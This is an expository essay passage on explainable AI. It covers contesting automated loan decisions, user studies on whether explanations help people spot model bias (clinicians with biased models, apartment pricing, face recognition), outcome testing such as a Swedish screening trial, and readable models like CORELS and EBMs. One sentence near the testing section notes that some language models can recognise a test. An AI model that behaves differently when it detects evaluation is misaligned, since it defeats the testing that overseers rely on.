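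*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an outside auditor or a group of users who pool many decisions and their explanations, then check them for consistency. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes, which suggest that such auditing is hard.

### Errors that are somewhere nearby

Contestability is a person's ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed. It differs from recourse, in which the person accepts the decision and learns what to change before applying again. Most technical work has dealt with recourse.

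*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines several levels of contestability by comparing a lender's decision with the lender's own aims. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay. It can't know who will, so it aims instead to lend to people whose chance of repaying, given their features, is above some threshold. It doesn't know that chance either and has to use a model's estimate, based on the data it has on file, so a refusal can go wrong at each of these steps.

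| Level, strongest first | What is wrong | What could show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normative contestability | the applicant would in fact have repaid | relevant facts that the model does not use |
| Epistemic contestability | her true features give her a high enough chance of repaying | wrong data about her, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestability | the model decides the case of some similar applicant wrongly | a counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
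| Somewhere inaccuracy | the model's estimate is off for some similar applicant | a LIME weight with the wrong sign |

Freiesleben and colleagues show that an odd explanation usually gets an applicant who contests a decision only to the two lowest levels, even if her intuition is right. People have often assumed that explanations help with contesting decisions because an odd one exposes a faulty model.

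One of their examples, slightly adapted, has a single feature x between 0 and 1 that equals the applicant's true chance of repaying. The lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is above 0.5, but its faulty model estimates 2x if x is below 0.5, and 2 − 2x otherwise. An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4, so the lender refuses her. She learns from a counterfactual that at 0.26 her estimate would have been 0.52 and she would have got the loan. She rightly objects that the lender should treat two such similar people alike. But their true chances of repaying are 0.2 and 0.26, so the lender should refuse both, and its mistake is approving the applicant at 0.26.

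LIME can give an even weaker clue. For an applicant with x = 0.6, the faulty model's estimate falls as x rises, so LIME gives x a negative weight. The weight should be positive, because x equals the chance of repaying. Yet there are no wrong decisions near this applicant. The model correctly approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7, because its estimates there, though wrong, are all on the right side of the threshold.

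Freiesleben and colleagues found a real conflict of this kind in the German credit data. A deep decision tree they trained on the data rejected someone who had asked for 1,344 marks. According to the closest counterfactual, the loan would have been approved if the applicant had asked for 38 marks more. If a larger loan can't make a borrower safer, the model is wrong about at least one of the two requests, but the explanation doesn't show which. The tree was right about only 68% of test cases, while approving everybody would have been right about 70%, so knowing the model's accuracy might have helped the applicant more than the explanation did.

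Their theorems cover counterfactuals, LIME and anchors, each combined with one type of intuition. They expect other explanation methods to do no better but have not proved it. They also set aside ethical objections, such as a complaint that the lender should not use postcodes at all.

### Evidence that could overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards. The simplest is evidence that the lender's data is wrong. Suppose the lender has recorded a short credit history for an applicant who can prove that hers is long, and the model scores her at 80 once the error is corrected. The lender can then keep refusing her only if it doubts its own model. To make this argument, the applicant has to know what data the lender holds about her and be able to try corrected values in the model.

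Predictive multiplicity, the existence of equally good models that disagree, is harder to use. Suppose the lender retrains its model 100 times, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random starting weights, and 30 of the models would approve the applicant while 70 would refuse her. If approval is the right decision, 70% of the models are wrong about her, and if refusal is right, 30% are. So a model drawn at random from this process has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. In general:

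chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of the share of models that approve and the share that refuse

Freiesleben and colleagues count this among the evidence that warrants reversal, but it seems too weak for that. The 30% describes the role of chance in which model the lender got, not the probability that this particular refusal was wrong. Reversing the refusal would also mean following the 30 models over the 70. A split like this is a good reason for a person to review the case, especially if it is close to even. The bound does not help detect an error that all the models share, such as one caused by biased labels, because the models would then agree and the bound would be 0.

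The third kind is what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence, meaning facts that the model doesn't take as features. For example, a student whom software flags for cheating might produce her drafts and notes. The decision may have been reasonable given the software's inputs, but it is no longer reasonable once the drafts are considered. In support, Freiesleben and colleagues offer a theorem that an ideal predictor with more features makes no more wrong decisions on average than one with fewer.

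This is true for a threshold of 50%, but not always for others. Suppose 100 applicants look alike to a lender, 80 of them will repay, and the lender requires a 75% chance of repayment. It approves all of them and makes 20 mistakes. New evidence then splits them into 50 people with a 90% chance and 50 with a 70% chance. The lender now approves the first group, with 5 mistakes, and refuses the second, with 35, so its mistakes rise from 20 to 40. The lender is still better off. A threshold of 75% makes sense only if a bad loan costs three times as much as a lost good customer, and if each lost good customer costs one unit, the lender's losses fall from 60 to 50. Evidence that helps the lender can therefore also lead it to refuse more applicants who would have repaid.

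In practice, the lender rarely has a model that can process whatever an applicant sends, so the two have to negotiate. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU data-protection law already gives people some claim to all this evidence, and that a lender that finds it too costly to provide should perhaps not automate the decision.

### Letting applicants ask their own questions

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence that is enough to overturn a decision from evidence that is enough to trigger a review, and they require only the latter. This removes much of the apparent conflict between the two papers. The applicant who could have had her loan by asking for 38 marks more has not shown that the lender should have approved her, but few people would deny that her case should be reviewed.

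Huang and Grote also consider discrimination. A single counterfactual, such as "If you were white, you would have been offered an interview", may be sufficient grounds for challenging a rejection, even if race was not the main reason for it. But the right counterfactual can be hard to find. A model might reject a woman who would still be rejected if only her ethnicity or only her gender were different, but would be accepted if she were a white man. With five protected yes/no traits, there are 31 combinations of changes to test, and an employer that chooses which counterfactual to send has an incentive to pick one that does not reveal discrimination.

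Wrong data poses the same difficulty. In one of their examples, a bank refuses a mortgage because it has recorded the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as higher than it is. She would learn of the error from a counterfactual only if it happened to involve that ratio and not, say, her savings. The bank could much more easily show her the record and ask whether it was correct.

They propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own what-if questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the field and some statistics. Freiesleben and colleagues want something similar, and Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend direct querying. The number has to be limited because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. A dozen queries would be enough for an applicant to learn how her postcode or a corrected income affects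 her score. But establishing that ten features together have no effect took roughly 20,000 queries, so an auditor with much freer access has to do that kind of check.

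## Whether explanations help people find bias and error

A doctor or loan officer who sees a model's output and an explanation for it might notice that the model is wrong and overrule it. Regulators have partly counted on this. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has called for medical AI to be explainable so that clinicians can review its reasoning. Most experiments testing whether people do notice a model's errors have had disappointing results.

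A good explanation should lead people to follow a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers have to measure these two effects separately, because an explanation that only makes people agree with the model more often will look useful in any experiment where the model is usually right.

### A readable model and an odd apartment

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants used a linear model to help them estimate apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people saw the model's formula. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight.

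The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it overvalued apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The first experiment, with 1,250 participants, ended with two such apartments. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Although people who could see the formula had the information needed to spot the problem, they stayed closer to the inflated prediction on the three-bathroom apartment than people who saw only the output. They also made worse estimates than that group on the two-bathroom apartment, where people who had no model did best.

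The formula helped people guess what the model would predict, and those who saw the two-feature version were the best at it. But they were no better at knowing when to trust the model. On ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better on average by copying the model.

Judging by the later experiments, the formula probably did harm by drawing people's attention away from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they encountered the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than people had in the first two. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and the harm from showing the formula almost disappeared. The participants were lay people with little at stake, so an experienced valuer might do better.

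### Clinicians with a biased model

In a randomised trial published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI they were right 73% of the time. They then saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on.

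| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The researchers had meant the heatmaps to reveal the bias. For the model that relied on age, the heatmaps highlighted signs of low bone density, which are irrelevant to pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice this and stop relying on the predictions.

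The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 lost points, but this may be chance, since the results are compatible with anything from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The trial is therefore consistent with a modest benefit, but not with the idea that heatmaps make a biased model safe. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall with heatmaps to argue against relying on explanations, but accuracy fell slightly further without them. The trial was also a web survey, and specialists who work with AI more often might read heatmaps better.

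Later work on images supports this. Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025), in *Do explanations expose bias?*, asked 40 people to compare heatmaps from a fair face-recognition model with heatmaps from two biased ones. The biased models had learned from data in which either light-skinned or dark-skinned faces appeared only from the front. People picked the fair model over one biased model 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance, but picked the other biased model over the fair one 58.1% of the time.

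A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of the studies it covered, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and a heatmap. The prediction clearly improved their accuracy, but the 0.8 points added by the heatmap were not statistically significant.

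### Shortcuts that nobody has pointed out

The clinicians saw a heatmap for each case but were not warned that the model might be faulty. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such a warning helps by comparing people who received one with people who did not. The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend various dog-breed classifiers for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of the classifiers were sound, and others relied on a shortcut that the researchers had planted in the training images.

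They saw one of three kinds of explanation or none. SmoothGrad produces a heatmap. TCAV measures how much an output depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes. Influence functions pick out the training images that most affected an output. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
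| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who were warned and used TCAV rated the faulty model below the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works when the user doesn't already know about the shortcut. That may be slightly too harsh. Among people who weren't warned, those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model 3 and the sound one 4, while those who saw no explanation rated both 4. A drop to 3 might make a careful engineer look further, though it probably wouldn't stop a hospital from buying the product.

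TCAV can only test for a concept that somebody has already thought of. In tests on X-rays, heatmaps often highlighted a hospital's tag even when the model ignored it, so an engineer who trusted them would raise false alarms. Blurred backgrounds were hard to detect with any of the methods. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers more hope that some explanations can reveal unknown shortcuts, but it relies on a computed measure and not on what people notice.

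Adebayo and colleagues needed a reliable way to tell which models used the shortcut, and they did this without explanations. They added the shortcut, such as the tag, to images that lacked it and counted how often the output switched to the class associated with it. They counted models that switched more than 85% of the time as faulty and those that switched less than 10% of the time as sound. Anyone who suspects a particular shortcut can run this test, but it is hard to know which shortcut to suspect.

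*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments, one of them with 242 people, that tested whether explanations help people predict an image classifier's output. Explanations that contained no useful information about the classifier made people worse at this than having no explanation.

### Bias against a group

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked lay people to judge whether applicants on a small-loans website would repay on time, with help from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. One version of the model used gender as a feature. The other used the applicant's university, which could serve as a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. The explanations showed how much each feature had contributed to the prediction.

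With the explanations, people noticed the bias when the feature was gender but not when it was university. In both versions, the explanations also made people accept the biased predictions more often, whether or not they had noticed anything unfair.

After ten applicants, the researchers told participants that the model favoured men, and told some of them which universities had mostly female students. For the model that used universities, people who learned both facts became more aware of the unfairness and approved more women. People who learned only about the bias did the same if they had the explanations. A loan officer who learns that an applicant's postcode counted against her would likewise need the refusal rates for each group.

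Other information can mislead people even if it is true. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, less often than if it had predicted that everyone would pass (94.8%). They showed 83 people the model's predictions with varying amounts of accurate but largely irrelevant information. People who saw the most agreed with the model on 82.6% of candidates, compared with 69.5% for the rest, and trusted it more than those who saw the least. Of the 28 people who saw the least, 12 mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out the model's rule.

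Correll and colleagues wrote these explanations to study the danger, but a company with worse motives can deliberately make the explanation of a discriminatory model look harmless.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its 48 participants decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles were adapted from the COMPAS data. They did this alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart showing how biased the AI was. The recommendations and charts were simulated, and half of the recommendations were wrong. Accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout, but the gap between the shares of black and white candidates whom a participant denied parole fell by almost half.

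Chance could produce the same pattern. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the AI and the chart. A gap counted as positive whichever group it favoured, so chance gaps did not cancel out. In the 8 decisions made alone, there were four candidates from each group, so one extra refusal would create a gap of 25 percentage points. A person who tossed a coin for every candidate would be unbiased but would still show a gap, and the gap would shrink as the number of decisions grew.

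| Condition | Decisions per person | Average gap in the study | Average gap from tossing a coin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 points | 27.3 points |
| With AI | 16 | 18.8 points | 19.6 points |
| With AI and bias chart | 32 | 14.4 points | 14.0 points |

Daish and colleagues write that they checked for this with a simulation and found no significant effect, which is hard to reconcile with the last column. Their idea may still be right, and it fits what Goyal and colleagues found about telling people of a bias, but it needs a test with the same number of decisions in each condition.

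### Where explanations have helped

Explanations have raised people's accuracy in several studies, usually by getting them to accept good advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, all the advice was correct, so anything that made clinicians agree with it more often would have improved their accuracy.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), when the AI was right, people followed it 69.9% of the time without a written explanation and 74.6% with one. When it was wrong, they corrected it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At those rates, explanations help more when the AI is more accurate, and so when people have fewer errors to catch. If the AI is right in 80 cases out of 100, explanations raise the number of correct decisions from about 64 to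 67. If it is right in only 30, the number is about 49 with or without them.

*Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) found that explanations had no significant effect on people's accuracy or their agreement with the model, although they made the task less tiring.

An explanation might help people catch an error if it lets them verify the AI's answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports an argument by Fok and Weld that explanations rarely make a person and an AI together better than either alone, because they don't allow this verification. For example, a loan officer who is told "the file shows two missed payments in March" can check the file and may discover that the payments belong to someone else, but if the explanation is "payment history: −0.25", she has nothing to check it against.

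A study of AI-supported fact-checking, *Show me the evidence* (2026), gives this some support. Its explanations picked out relevant parts of the evidence and described how they bore on the AI's verdict. People who saw these explanations relied on wrong verdicts no more than people who had no explanation, whereas in earlier studies, summaries that simply argued for a verdict had misled readers. The evidence may account for the difference, but the comparison is between separate studies. This finding also doesn't show that the explanations helped people spot errors. *Show me the evidence* warns that selective quotation could be very persuasive.

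### Cards that say what may be inferred

If people draw the wrong conclusions from explanations, one remedy is to tell them which conclusions are safe. Günther and colleagues proposed explanation cards for this purpose in October 2026, including one on savings for a German credit model.

The cards address assumptions a reader is likely to make, for example that saving more than the suggested amount would also work, that the advice will still hold if her other circumstances change slightly, and that similar applicants would get similar advice. The lender has the model, so it can work out where each assumption holds and put the answer on the card in plain words. The German card even lists the other applicants refused for the same reason, who are those under 26 and a half with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings.

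The card for SHAP is more technical. When a doctor wants to know how a patient's age affects the predicted risk of heart disease, the software takes the 50 most similar patients, varies each one's age and records how much the prediction changes. It then draws the largest and smallest changes as a band around the SHAP values. The doctor can read the chart as the effect of age only if the band is narrow.

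The main advantage of cards is that they shift the work from the reader to the provider, who is much better placed to do it. Günther and colleagues think cards could also help companies meet Article 13 of the AI Act, which will require high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output.

Nobody has yet tested the cards on people, and the experiments give mixed evidence about whether they would help. A short note about unusual apartments worked where a full formula had failed. But a card adds information, and additional information made Correll and colleagues' participants trust a discriminatory model. A card also describes the limits of an explanation, not the quality of the model. The lender that uses postcodes could issue an accurate card saying that an applicant would be approved anywhere outside N, whatever her age or job. Adding the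 refusal rates for each group would be more useful, because that sort of information helped in Goyal and colleagues' experiment.

### Testing outcomes instead

Refusal rates come from testing a model rather than explaining it, and some critics think regulators should ask for tests instead of explanations. Mint's *It's pointless asking AI to 'explain' itself*, an opinion piece from January 2026, argues that control over AI depends on tracking and testing its outcomes. The philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and London argued that careful evidence that a treatment helps matters more than an explanation of how it works. Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people mostly want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as preventing discrimination, and that there are often other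 ways to achieve them.

The strongest evidence on this side is a Swedish randomised trial of breast-cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published its full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had also shown that AI cut the work of reading images by 44%.

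No explanation of the software could have established these results. A heatmap can show that a model relied on the right part of the breast, but it can't show that women are better off when a hospital uses the model. The trial tested radiologists and software together, as hospitals would use them, so its results reflected both the model's errors and human errors of the kind Jabbour and colleagues found.

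Cancer screening suits this kind of test unusually well because missed cancers are usually found later. A lender could run a comparable test only by approving a random sample of the people it normally refuses and accepting the losses.

Even in a very good trial, an average can hide worse results in a smaller group. Suppose that 90% of cancers occur in one group of women and 10% in another, and that 73.8% are detected in both groups without AI. If AI raises detection to 82.2% in the larger group but lowers it to 65% in the smaller one, the overall figure still rises to 80.5%. These group figures are invented, and nothing suggests that the Swedish trial had such a gap. But to rule one out, researchers must record which group each woman belongs to and include enough cancers from the smaller group to measure detection there. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, advises them to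 ask whether a study included patients like theirs and how the tool performed in subgroups.

Tests also cover only the conditions in which they are run. The bias in Amsterdam's welfare model changed direction between the city's first tests and the live pilot. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* found a similar reversal between hospitals in a system that assesses surgeons' skill. At one hospital, the system's explanations were more reliable for one group of surgeons (0.54) than for another (0.47). At a second, they scored 0.63 for both groups, and at a third the gap was reversed (0.58 and 0.63). An audit at any one hospital would have been misleading about the other two. Language models are harder still to test, because some of them can recognise a test.

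Most of the real limits of testing are poor reasons to rely on explanations instead. An explanation won't reveal a gap between groups to someone without group data, and heatmaps did not alert clinicians to a model that was plainly wrong. When a test is too narrow, it is usually better to widen it and repeat it after the model is in use.

The case for explanations is stronger when they are used to check a decision about one person. A lender may have tested its model thoroughly and still have the wrong credit history on file for an applicant. She can't use the model's average performance to contest the decision, but she can use a letter that names her short credit history as the reason and shows her the record.

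Explanations can also help people decide what to test, as heatmaps did with the copyright tag in the horse photographs. Results from Adebayo and colleagues suggest that such discoveries are less common than the famous examples imply. Still, a method that takes little effort and sometimes works is worth using before a model goes into service.

### Whether people are black boxes too

Some defenders of opaque models point out that human decision-makers are opaque too. Nobody can inspect a loan officer's brain, and the reasons she gives may not be her real ones. Goyal and colleagues mention an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan in which résumés with a "White-sounding" name were more likely to get an interview than otherwise identical résumés with an "African-American-sounding" name. Presumably few of the employers would have given the name as their reason. If society accepts decisions from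 people like these, it seems unfair to refuse a more accurate model because its decisions can't be explained.

This is a good argument for comparing a model with whatever it would replace. The Swedish trial made that comparison, and the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study were wrong about a quarter of the time before AI was involved. A hospital that rejected a better system for being opaque would be giving its patients worse care to uphold a standard it doesn't apply to its staff.

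It is a weaker argument for giving up on explanations. Society doesn't simply trust human decision-makers. Officials have to give reasons, lawyers can question them and courts can overturn their decisions. A caseworker can also consider a fact that the form has no box for, while a model can use only its input features. Ten loan officers with different prejudices will refuse different people, so an applicant can try another branch. But a single model applies the same mistake to everyone, and if several lenders buy it, an applicant it wrongly refuses may have nowhere else to go.

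The comparison also leaves out how much easier a model is to examine than a person. Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send invented résumés to real employers and wait for replies. A lender can change one fact in an application and rerun its model in less than a second, as many times as it likes. It can't test its staff this way, so it has less excuse for not knowing how its model treats people.

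## Models built to be readable from the start

The explanation methods described so far all start from a black box that somebody has already chosen. A lender could instead choose a model that people can read, and then it would not need a second model to explain the first. Rudin thinks organisations should do this whenever the stakes are high. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Explanations of black boxes are unreliable.
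2. If the features are facts with a plain meaning, such as income or number of arrests, a readable model is often as accurate as a black box.
3. In a high-stakes decision, a flawed model costs more than the extra work of building a readable one.
4. So high-stakes decisions should use readable models.

Rudin bases the first premise mainly on the mismatch between surrogates and the models they imitate, but she also has practical worries about black boxes. A judge often has to combine a score with facts that the model leaves out. COMPAS scores, for example, don't factor in how serious the current charge is, and a judge who can't see the formula may assume that they do.

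Typing errors are another worry. COMPAS has more than 130 inputs, and if clerks get 1% of them wrong, 73% of questionnaires contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99<sup>130</sup>). Many of these mistakes may be harmless, since the developer says most of the questions don't affect the risk score, but a defendant can't tell which ones do.

### Rule lists, points and curves

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that a person reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. Rudin gives an example that an algorithm called CORELS learned from the Broward County records:

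1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

For a 22-year-old with two prior offences, the second rule applies, and that is the whole computation. It looks like a rule of thumb, but CORELS searched for the list with the lowest value of

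share of past cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. A list of three rules that is wrong about 34% of cases scores 0.37, and a list of ten that is wrong about 30% scores 0.40, so CORELS would choose the shorter list. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them without evaluating them. It found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

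According to Rudin, this list is as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward data and has similar rates of both kinds of error. That isn't a high standard, since ProPublica's counts imply that COMPAS was right about only two-thirds of defendants. Still, the courts were paying for a secret formula that predicted reoffending no better than three rules anyone could check.

Doctors have long used points-based scores, in which a person adds up a few whole numbers. RiskSLIM, another algorithm from Rudin's group, learned this one for predicting an arrest within three years of release:

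| Fact | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Prior arrest for a local ordinance offence | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, 1 means 50.0%, 2 means 73.1% and 3 means 88.1%. A 20-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them for a local ordinance offence, has 2 points. Rounding the weights of an ordinary linear model to whole numbers tends to produce a poor scoring system, so RiskSLIM searches for whole-number weights directly, which is a much harder calculation. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a medical score by hand before using RiskSLIM.

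A generalised additive model replaces the fixed points with a curve for each feature:

total = constant + f<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>) + f<sub>2</sub>(x<sub>2</sub>) + … + f<sub>p</sub>(x<sub>p</sub>)

Each f can take any shape, so risk can stay flat until age 50 and then climb. Developers often add terms for a few pairs of features, and they can draw each of these terms as a heat map. The lender's formula, 20 + 30 × income + 10 × history + 20 × both, is a tiny model of this kind with one pair term.

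### An explanation that is also the calculation

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained an additive model to estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The model adds its terms to get a total, and the risk is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−total</sup>). If, for simplicity, all the other terms are 0 for an 86-year-old patient with a temperature above 41.5 °C, her total comes only from her age and temperature.

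| Term | Contribution |
| --- | --- |
| Constant (a risk of about 10%) | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature above 41.5 °C | +1.00 |
| Total | −0.85 |

A total of −0.85 gives a risk of 30%. The table that explains the estimate is also what the model uses to compute it, so a doctor who adds up the numbers gets the model's own answer. LIME would give her the answer of a linear approximation fitted around this patient's case. She can also look up how the estimate would change at 38 °C because she has the whole temperature curve, whereas SHAP values alone would give her only temperature's contribution for this patient.

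The model is still a simplification of the world. Before training it, the developer ruled out terms that combine three or more features. If that was a mistake, the model will be less accurate, and anyone with test data can measure by how much. When someone simplifies a black box after training in order to explain it, a mistake makes the explanation less accurate, which is harder to notice.

### Asthma and pneumonia

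In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The idea was to admit patients with a high risk of dying and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of data, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple additive model with a straight line for each feature. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

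Another method in the project learned if-then rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The records did show this pattern, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital treatment their risk is much higher, so a hospital that followed the rule would have turned away people who badly needed to be admitted.

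Since the rule learner had learned this pattern, the neural networks surely had too. The researchers could have repaired a network, for example by retraining it without the asthma feature, but they decided against using a network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received especially intensive care, for example, a network might have predicted that pregnancy lowered risk. The researchers instead used readable models such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model also gave asthma a negative weight, but they could easily change it.

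Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. Their model, with 46 curves and 10 pair terms, also rated asthma as protective. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, patterns that no one had noticed in the original study. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, adds that the 1990s network had probably also learned such patterns for chest pain and heart disease without anyone knowing.

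Doctors can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one doesn't push the predictions up or down overall. Choosing how far asthma should raise the risk is harder, because the records mostly describe asthma patients who got intensive care. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes another repair, adding a feature highly correlated with asthma and retraining. The model would then probably show asthma by itself as raising the risk.

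Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the original model is correct for a health insurer, which wants to know how patients fare under normal care, and is dangerous only when it helps decide who gets that care.

I think this example is the best argument for readable models, because an ordinary accuracy test would have favored the faulty model. The test patients came from the same records as the training patients, so a model that rated asthma as protective would have scored slightly better than a repaired one. A clinical trial might have exposed the fault, but only by putting patients with asthma at risk.

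The case also depended on readers knowing that asthma is dangerous. Laypeople who saw a simple formula for apartment prices did not correct its errors, and even a doctor might not question an odd curve for blood sodium.

### How accurate readable models are

On the pneumonia data, making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy. The additive model with pair terms had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) and 0.846 for a random forest. The 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so they were roughly as accurate as these models.

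Rudin gives the example of a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO required entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Her team entered an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that the black boxes were no more accurate.

More recent tests of many methods mostly agree about credit, but not about everything else. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, picked 51 data sets out of 1,053 and ran 16 types of model on them. One was the explainable boosting machine (EBM), the additive type that Amsterdam used for Smart Check. These are the AUCs on seven of the data sets, using each model's best settings:

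| Data set | Linear model | EBM | Best other model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home-equity credit (FICO) | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Credit-card default | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| German credit | 0.781 | 0.790 | 0.796 |
| Diabetes | 0.832 | 0.840 | 0.844 |
| Customers leaving a company | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.932 |
| Airline satisfaction | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.995 |
| Use of coupons by drivers | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 |

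On the three credit data sets, the EBM is within 0.006 of the best model. On the coupons it is 0.045 behind.

Black boxes have improved since then. The best are now pretrained networks, which have learned from many other tables and can make predictions for a new one without further training. *TabAbax* (2026) gives the TabArena ratings of 99 methods as of October 2026. These are chess-style ratings, in which a 400-point lead means winning on about 10 data sets for every one lost.

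| Method | Rating | Chance of beating the EBM on a data set | Average shortfall from the best method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained network) | 1957 | 98% | 4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1410 | 71% | 17% |
| EBM | 1254 | | 21% |
| Linear model | 988 | 18% | 34% |

Rudin's second premise therefore needs qualifying. The EBM usually loses to boosted trees, which many organisations use, but not by much. It nearly always loses to the new networks, and by a considerably larger margin on average. The ratings don't show how much of the networks' lead carries over to credit data, where there may be little room for improvement.

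The type of readable model matters too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 readable methods on 216 data sets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, performed best at predicting numbers. For yes/no outcomes, the EBM was only slightly better than the other methods, and the rankings changed from one data set to the next, so a lender has to try several methods. Methods that search for the shortest possible model took much longer to train.

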